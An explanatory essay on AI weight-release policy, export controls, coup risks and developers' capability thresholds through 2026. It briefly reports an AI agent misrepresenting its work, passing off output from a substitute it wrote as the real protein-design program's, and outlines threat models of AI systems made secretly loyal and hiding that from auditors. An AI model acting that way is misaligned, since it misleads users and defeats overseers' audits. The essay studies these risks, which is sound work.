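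The US government combined the two reasons in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued in January 2025. The rule cites the danger of terrorists getting model weights, as well as foreign armies' use of AI for planning and autonomous weapons and foreign governments' use of it for surveillance. It also states that national security requires the United States to stay ahead in AI. To keep that lead, it limited chip exports so that even approved data-centre companies outside the closest US allies would get only enough chips for clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models.

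For weights, the rule used training computation as a stand-in for capability. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could move such weights among those countries without a licence, and could store them in most other places if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to send the weights to companies based anywhere else, though those companies could still use the models as hosted services.

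The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights, however much computing power had gone into training them. At the time, no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". It also exempted further training of an open model, up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

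The limit for closed models rose with the best open one. A closed model needed no licence if its training took fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect:

licence limit = the larger of 10^26 and *N*

where *N* is the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If a new open model raised *N* to 3 × 10^26, a company could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but would still need a licence for one trained with 4 × 10^26. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the limit "float upwards". The bureau's reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download.

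This made the rule a relative threshold, with an odd result. An American company would probably have been refused a licence to send a powerful model's weights to a Brazilian company for storage on a guarded server, but it could have published the same weights without a licence. Publishing them would also have freed its competitors to export anything weaker. The bureau observed in 2025 that open models were well behind closed ones, and the exemption makes sense if that remains true. If open models had caught up, the rule would have stopped controlling weights, because no closed model would have been more powerful than the models anyone could download.

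The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, so there is no record of how such a limit works in practice. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct.

### Export controls in 2026

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order that shut off Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 was the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The order cut off hosted access, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted. The stated reason was misuse, as officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, but the order denied the models to friendly foreigners as well as hostile ones.

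Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying others a model doesn't keep a country ahead, because they learn to look elsewhere. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before the order, and the figure excludes the many people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, but it does show that developers who can switch easily often choose a Chinese model.

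In July, American officials considered penalties over Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Another option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. The penalties would be for the alleged copying, regardless of what the model could do. Listing a company could slow its next model by denying it American technology, but it would not remove weights that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can still work after publication only "at the right chokepoints".

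Few commentators have defended controls on American open models. One writer in Just Security warned in August that shutting down American open-weight development would mostly send other countries to Chinese models. Another Just Security writer preferred to decide model by model, arguing that controls would force developers to check who their users were, which would end open access without stopping misuse at home. A commentary in Tech Policy Press opposed a ban but supported holding open models to the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

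On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed limits on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence. The ministry cited misuse, security and the need to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that Beijing views these tools as vital to its competition with Washington, but Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the revision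 isn't officially aimed at any country.

The capability clause would target a lead in AI more directly than any Western safety framework does. It could cover a model for being among the best in the world, even if the model wouldn't help a terrorist. The size limit is cruder, since a well-trained model with 1.9 trillion parameters may be more useful than a poorly trained one with 2.1 trillion.

The draft would give Beijing a say over open releases without banning them. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

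| Measure | What triggers it | Who is denied the model | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Closed weights above 10^26 operations and ahead of the best open model | China and other countries of concern; most other countries could only use hosted versions | American developers and companies from 18 allies |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | A suspected way around safeguards against hacking | All foreign nationals; in practice, every customer | Anthropic, apart from its foreign staff |
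| China's draft, October 2026 | At least 2 trillion parameters, or certain world-leading capabilities | Foreigners who want their own copy, unless Beijing allows it | Chinese developers, who could still sell hosted access abroad |

All three measures would protect a country's lead over others without limiting what its own government or companies could do with the model.

### Sharing capabilities to prevent a coup

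*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses the danger of people using AI to seize power in their own country. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power: developing weapons, controlling military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. AI research matters too, because a project that automated it could quickly acquire the other skills. Of the six skills listed, developers' misuse tests regularly cover only cyber offence and the biological and chemical part of weapons development.

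Forethought describes three ways such AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders, with AI systems built to obey him.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive could have AI systems do a company's research and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this on, until the army bought systems descended from them.
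- **Exclusive access.** A small group with far better AI than everyone else could hack military robots, build new weapons in secret or plan a political takeover.

These could reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. The plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

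Exclusive access is the part most relevant to releases. Forethought expects developers to withhold their strongest hacking and military capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and to delay the release of less dangerous models too. Once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability between developers' internal models and public ones. Withholding a model to prevent misuse can therefore help create the conditions for a coup, even if everyone involved means well.

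Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with "multiple independent stakeholders" so that no small group has them alone. This suggests giving access to several trusted parties, rather than releasing open weights. Forethought also wants developers to prevent unauthorised access to models without guardrails, with security strong enough to stop even senior executives. Publishing the weights would defeat that security. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid merging AI development into one national project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

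Under such an arrangement, the developer would still withhold its strongest models from the public, but it would no longer be the only one with access to them. Forethought doesn't specify a capability level at which sharing should begin, but says protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A developer would need to test for that ability in addition to running its misuse tests.

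The arrangement also depends on the recipients being independent in practice. A court or legislature that could reach the model only through the company's servers might lose access when it needed to investigate the company. Giving it a copy of the weights would solve this but add another place from which they could leak. Each recipient would also need computing power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of AI as efficient as a human brain, so an auditor with a few thousand copies might struggle to keep up. Releasing the weights openly would leave the same gap in computing power on a larger scale.

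### Limiting research instead of release

Besides these measures, which affect who can use a finished model, some proposals would slow the development of new ones. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

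Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for a law. One of its five parts is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

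A newly trained model that advances the frontier triggers Anthropic's two-week wait, with no need to show that the model could help an attacker. During the wait, Anthropic promises only not to use the model for research into making future models more capable. The pledge doesn't deny anything to people outside the company, and as worded, Anthropic could sell the model during those two weeks.

A 14-day wait is short, and it would set Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 14 days, the company would make 21 days' worth of unaided progress instead of 28. Once the wait ended, researchers using the new model would make up the missing seven days' worth in three and a half days. With a 90-day wait, the company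 would lose 45 days' worth of unaided progress.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, which might be long enough for governments to react.

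Amodei wants the speed limit more to allow time for safety work than to spread power, and he rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The speed limit could still narrow a company's lead, since a competitor whose models don't advance the frontier wouldn't have to wait. Withholding weights widens the lead, because the company can use its model for research from the first day while no one else has it.

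A speed limit would also be hard to combine with open weights. If a company published a frontier model during the waiting period, laboratories in other countries could immediately use it for research. Regulators would probably have to delay publication until the period ended, so a limit on building models would become a temporary limit on publishing them.

### Developers' stated reasons

No developer is known to have withheld weights with the stated aim of avoiding a concentration of power. This is unsurprising, because a company that withholds its weights remains the only one that has the model. Withholding would spread power only if publication mainly strengthened someone already more powerful, such as a competitor with far more chips. Anthropic comes closest. Its threshold for automated research mentions the global balance of power, but the company's response is to protect the weights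 and monitor its staff.

The newest policy from a leading open-weight developer doesn't mention power as a reason either. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, describes the rules that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters it uses on its own service, and compare it in each area with other companies' models:

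- A model weaker than the best open one can go out after the usual safety tests.
- A model at least as strong as the best open one, but behind the best hosted ones, needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee.
- A model that matches or beats the best hosted ones also needs committee approval, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek still supports open weights, and these levels make sense for limiting misuse, since a model weaker than the best open one adds little danger. As with the Diffusion Rule, the limits move when someone else publishes a better model. But the strictest review applies to the models that would do most to end another company's lead. If a hosted American model were far ahead in cyber offence and DeepSeek matched it, publishing the weights would end that company's monopoly but also help attackers. The reported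 criteria would require DeepSeek's committee to consider the risk from attackers, but not the effect on the monopoly.

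## Which thresholds models have crossed first

DeepSeek's rules, like most developers', would stop a release because of the risk of misuse. Whether such rules take effect before AI gives its owners much power depends partly on which capabilities arrive first. Biology came first, according to developers' announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons to new models in mid-2025, and Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in November 2026, almost 18 months after its first biological precautions. These dates are hard to compare because the companies acted on suspicion in biology, while in AI research Anthropic dropped its lower threshold just as models were approaching it.

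### Biology in the summer of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters for requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with stronger protection for its weights. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. It wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became essential, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed them.

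OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. It chose caution because its earlier models were already close to that level, and the small improvements in each new model might have added up to reach it. In August, OpenAI gave the same reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning version as High.

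OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields, in some cases by reducing days of research to minutes. A beginner would still have needed laboratory skills, and the model's mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model beat OpenAI's earlier ones but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a virology test, every model OpenAI tried beat the human average of 40 percent, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI had never rated High in biology. No single score showed that a model had crossed the threshold, so OpenAI had to weigh all of them.

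On August 1, Google said in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google sets this level below the actual threshold so that it has time to respond. Three leading developers had now warned about biological risks from their models within about ten weeks, though none had said that its model definitely gave novices dangerous help.

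Failing to rule out a danger is much easier than demonstrating it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule out the danger will therefore tend to declare crossings early. Declaring early does little harm to a developer that hosts its model, but a developer of open weights would have to cancel the release, so it has a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

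### How much the models helped novices

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had some evidence from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded them. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. That is a large difference, but a good plan is only the first step in acquiring a weapon.

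The research group Active Site tested the practical work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models, while the rest had the internet but no AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

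The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but chance could explain the difference. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

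The trial is the best available evidence on what the first crossings meant, because it took place during the same months and tested people's lab work. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most. But the trial was too small to detect any but a very large effect on finishing the whole series. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, a standard test would have given about an 18 percent probability of a gap that large arising by chance. An increase in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying to make a weapon.

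The participants were also ordinary volunteers who had a few weeks. A determined attacker might spend a year on the task, which would give an AI system more time to help fix mistakes but also more time to introduce them. The result applies to the models of 2025, and those of late 2026 are much better. The precautions of 2025 may therefore have come too early for the models they covered but still have been in place by the time models gave serious help.

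### Automated research and the moving threshold

In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

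Models approached the lower threshold within months. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the company already found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but said that being confident about this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

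Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy. GovAI says the new version kept only the higher research threshold and dropped the promise to make a written case, though Anthropic's regular Risk Reports may include some of the same material. So Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed the lower threshold. For biology, it had treated a model as crossing the threshold once it couldn't confidently rule this out. Under the same rule, the first research crossing would have come six to nine months after Opus 4 instead of nearly 18.

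GovAI also reports that Anthropic criticized its own old policy for giving it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The biological safeguards of 2025 were expensive to develop, but Anthropic could add them and keep selling its models. The dates developers announce therefore partly reflect how much each announcement would have cost them.

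Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the higher threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

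A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the expected pace of progress can meet the threshold even if no single model does. Anthropic also said Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing its research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmarks show that progress has sped up only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waits for the results will decide too late. But outsiders can't judge whether the expectation is reasonable, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic also required METR, which had seen some of the forecasts, to leave them out of its public assessment.

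The evidence suggested that existing models were close to the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that the company's progress in July was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Meeting this threshold, like meeting the first biological ones, doesn't mean that models already pose the danger it is meant to guard against.

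OpenAI's first known rating of a model as High for AI self-improvement came a week after Anthropic's declaration. In August 2026, OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, the other two areas it tracks, but not in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rates Astra High for self-improvement and its companion model, Sol, below High. OpenAI's High level requires far less than a doubling of the pace of AI progress. By its own ratings, OpenAI reached High in self-improvement 13 to 16 months after its first precaution in biology.

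The table counts the months from the release of Opus 4. It includes one cyber crossing for comparison, from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date | Developer and model | Area | What the developer concluded | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological and other weapons | Not yet determined; safeguards added as a precaution | 0 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry, High | No definitive evidence; treated as High | 2 |
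| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons of mass destruction | At an early-warning level | 2 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Entry-level AI research | Hard to rule out; more reporting promised | 6 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Entry-level AI research | Below the threshold, but harder still to rule out | 9 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Reached | 15 |
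| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated AI research | Met, based on expected progress | 18 |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement, High | Rated High | 18 |

### Economic weight at the time

When developers began taking precautions against biological misuse, they were growing fast but were still small relative to the world economy. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $10 billion in June 2025. Anthropic's passed $5 billion in August, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. Together, that was about 0.014 percent of the world's roughly $110 trillion annual output.

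Revenue is an imperfect sign of power because it measures only what customers pay. A developer could gain more power by keeping its best model for its own research or by giving it to an army, and a company that sells access is sharing the capability with its customers. But there is little sign that anyone had such a hidden advantage in mid-2025, because the models weren't good enough to provide one.

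Experts who tested ChatGPT agent found it nearly as knowledgeable as a specialist but worse at tasks with several steps, where it gave incomplete answers and had technical faults. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked it to use a protein-design program, it couldn't install the program, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's. A model like this could answer many questions, but nobody could have used it to replace a ministry or a research department.

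OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached the point of warning of biological risks at nearly the same time, so no single company had these abilities to itself. The public evidence from the summer of 2025 shows nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Late 2026 is harder to judge. If Anthropic's forecast is right, its models will soon double its rate of progress, and a competitor without similar tools would quickly fall behind. OpenAI seems to have similar tools, since GPT-6.2 Astra could already give every researcher the equivalent of an experienced engineer. Anthropic's declaration is therefore stronger evidence that a few companies may pull away from the rest than that one company is about to dominate the others.

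### Open models and the biology line

Open models came close to the biology threshold almost as soon as hosted models reached it, at least on tests of knowledge. Several open models roughly matched OpenAI's hosted model o3 on OpenAI's test of practical know-how in biology. Zhang reports that the best models on that test came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two of those open models came out within a week of the first hosted models released with precautions. DeepSeek published R1-0528 six days after Anthropic released Opus 4, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent.

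OpenAI had described its models just before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of High. Judged by this one test, an open model as good as o3 would then have been just short of High, but the test didn't capture everything that mattered. ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3 was in finding and combining information from many sources. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that mostly depended on thorough literature searches. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

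Open models also became good at searching and browsing the web. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, got the best results of any model at the time on these tasks. A month earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology. General benchmarks can't show that either open model was as useful to an attacker as the hosted ones. But they suggest that by January 2026, about eight months after Opus 4 and six after ChatGPT agent, open models had most of the abilities that had led to the first precautions.

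Epoch AI, a research institute, put the overall open-weight lag at six months to a year. Adding that to the crossings of May and July 2025 also gives a similar answer, a date between November 2025 and July 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published at the end of that period, was much stronger than K2.5 and was probably at least as helpful in biology as a hosted model from a year earlier. RAND's finding in July that open models did surprisingly well on biology tasks supports this.

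These are estimates of when open models reached the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI became worried. The Active Site trial suggests that models at this level were still far from reliably helping a novice. But reaching it is more serious for an open model, because users can run it without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI added as soon as they had doubts.

Misuse testing has delayed at least one open release. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open model planned for the following week so the company could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI found no reason in the tests to withhold the model and published it as gpt-oss on August 5, after a delay of less than a month.

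Examples of developers cancelling an open release over misuse are harder to find. Meta cited safety concerns about its largest models, but it also had commercial reasons to keep them private. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but the company doesn't publish the weights of its leading models anyway, so people who rely on open weights lost no access.

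The order in which hosted developers' models crossed the thresholds therefore had little effect on open-weight releases. If Moonshot and DeepSeek had adopted the standard that Anthropic applied in May 2025, and had withheld any model they couldn't clear, they would probably have stopped publishing their best models by early 2026. Open models would then have fallen behind hosted ones well before any company expected AI to double the pace of its research. Instead, both companies kept publishing their best models, and by July 2026 the best open model was only a few months behind the best hosted ones.

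### Limits of a single sequence

The order depends heavily on where developers set their thresholds. Their first biological threshold was fairly low: help for beginners with known weapons. The research threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 is very high, since it requires a whole company's progress to double. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a higher biological threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. According to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 gave such help. In the same month, Anthropic struggled to rule out that the model could automate an entry-level researcher, so by this comparison advanced biology and basic research automation arrived together.

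The available tests probably also affected the dates. By 2025 developers had large sets of biology questions with scores from human experts, so they could see models approaching the threshold. Measuring how much AI speeds up research takes longer and is more open to dispute, because developers must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Some of the 18-month gap may exist because this is harder to test than biology.

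The results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not independent, because the companies train similar kinds of models on much the same public text and all put great effort into programming, which helps with AI research. Their models learned a lot of biology from textbooks and scientific papers before they could carry out long tasks on their own. That may explain why help for novices came first, but it reflects how these companies have built AI so far.

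Developers could also change the order deliberately. If they removed virology from their training data, as Greenblatt suggests, their models might reach the research threshold while still giving beginners little help with a virus. The models would then pass misuse tests, so developers could release weights capable of speeding up a rival's research. Conversely, a specialised model trained on biological data could be too dangerous to publish but useless for AI research, and give its owner little economic power.

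## Absolute capability or a lead over rivals as the source of advantage

A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be dangerous even if a hundred other models could do the same. By contrast, a model gives its owner a lead only while competitors don't have an equally good model. A developer can therefore assess the risk of misuse by testing its own model, but to judge whether the model confers power, it also has to know how capable other models are, including those that competitors keep private.

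A model can trail its rivals and still be capable enough to do harm. In October 2026 the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was more than half a year behind the best hosted ones. It still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch AI, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Attackers could use such a model against people with unpatched browsers even though better models exist.

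This division has exceptions. The harm from misuse depends partly on how well equipped defenders are, and a government that wants to replace its soldiers and officials needs AI that is good enough for the job, whether or not other governments have it. But contests between companies or between states depend mostly on relative capability, and theorists disagree about what kind of lead wins them.

### A decisive lead

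In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before anyone else starts, whereas a takeoff lasting decades gives competitors time to copy what works. With a takeoff of months or years, one project might or might not gain the advantage. Bostrom compared these periods with past races for strategic technologies, in which the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

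In a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the common view that a gradual takeoff would prevent any one project from dominating. He assumed that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

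A short lead contains more progress when progress is fast. In 1850 most armies still carried muzzle-loading muskets, and an army with the rifles and artillery of 1880 would have beaten them easily. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a project would need a three-year lead to be as far ahead as that army. At 100 times the speed, it would need less than four months, which is about how far open models now trail hosted ones. Progress is nowhere near that fast yet, so by this reasoning the present lag is well short of decisive. Copying and spying might also speed up, which would shorten leads.

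The lead that matters most here is over the next-best developer, which usually keeps its own weights private. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February. When several companies are nearly level, withholding weights puts them all ahead of everyone who can't train such a model, but it doesn't put any of them ahead of the others. If one of them later took a clear lead, open models might be the main alternative left, but they would be further behind than its closed competitors.

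### Scale

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better chips and algorithms make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given ability. More organisations can then afford such a model, which the paper calls the *access effect*. The same savings also let the biggest spenders train more capable models, which it calls the *performance effect*. As a result, the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first, even as existing ones spread.

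Suppose the cost of a given level of ability halves every year, and compare a company that spends $1 billion on training with a university that spends $10 million. The university will match the company's current model in a little under seven years. But throughout those years the company can buy 100 times as much training, so it has years to profit from each new capability before the university can train a model that has it.

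Published weights cut this delay to the time needed to download a file, but they don't give the university more chips to run the model on. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries used their full shares to run the same open model, there would be about seven American copies for every Chinese one. The difference matters most for work where extra copies keep helping, such as searching for drugs or software flaws, and hardly matters for tasks like transcribing a meeting, where one competent copy is enough.

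The largest investors can also give some warning of misuse if they encounter dangerous capabilities first, because they can tell governments while few others have them. Pilz, Heim and Brown want investors to give this warning and governments to use the time to build defences. But a longer warning period also extends the time those investors have the capabilities to themselves.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

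The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people who study great powers pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise a country's power mainly by making many industries more productive. This takes decades, and the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most.

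Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook other economies by spreading machine production through its factories, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States stayed ahead, in Ding's view because it was better at using computers throughout its economy.

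If Ding is right about AI, a country whose firms use models well could lose little by having models a few months behind the best. Open weights would help firms do this because they are cheap and adaptable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. But hosted services also spread AI through an economy, so withholding weights would slow adoption only where hosted access was unavailable, unreliable or too expensive.

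Cheap models also have to be good enough to be worth adopting. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. R1 was about four months behind the best hosted models at release and K3 was about three months behind, so the difference in usefulness came mostly from the models' absolute capability and very little from the size of their lag.

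The weak point in applying Ding's theory to AI is that the technologies he studied needed people to adopt them, and training enough engineers took a generation. AI that could reorganise a company by itself might spread much faster. AI that could do research might also bring its owner large gains before ordinary firms had adopted the technology.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without conquering anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, a head start gives a country a constant percentage lead. If two countries follow the same path at 10 percent a year and one is a year ahead, its economy is always 10 percent larger. Forethought argues that AI could make growth itself speed up, because AI and robots would produce more AI and robots as well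 as better technology. The leading country's percentage lead would then increase every year.

A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose that output grows in inverse proportion to the time left before some date *T*, so that it would become infinite at *T*, and that the second country follows the same path *L* years later. At time *t*:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 1 + *L* / (*T* − *t*)

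With a lag of one year, the leader is 10 percent larger when *T* is ten years away, twice as large when it is one year away, and 11 times as large when it is about five weeks away. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, since it would run out of energy, materials or land, but the leader only needs to follow it long enough to get far ahead.

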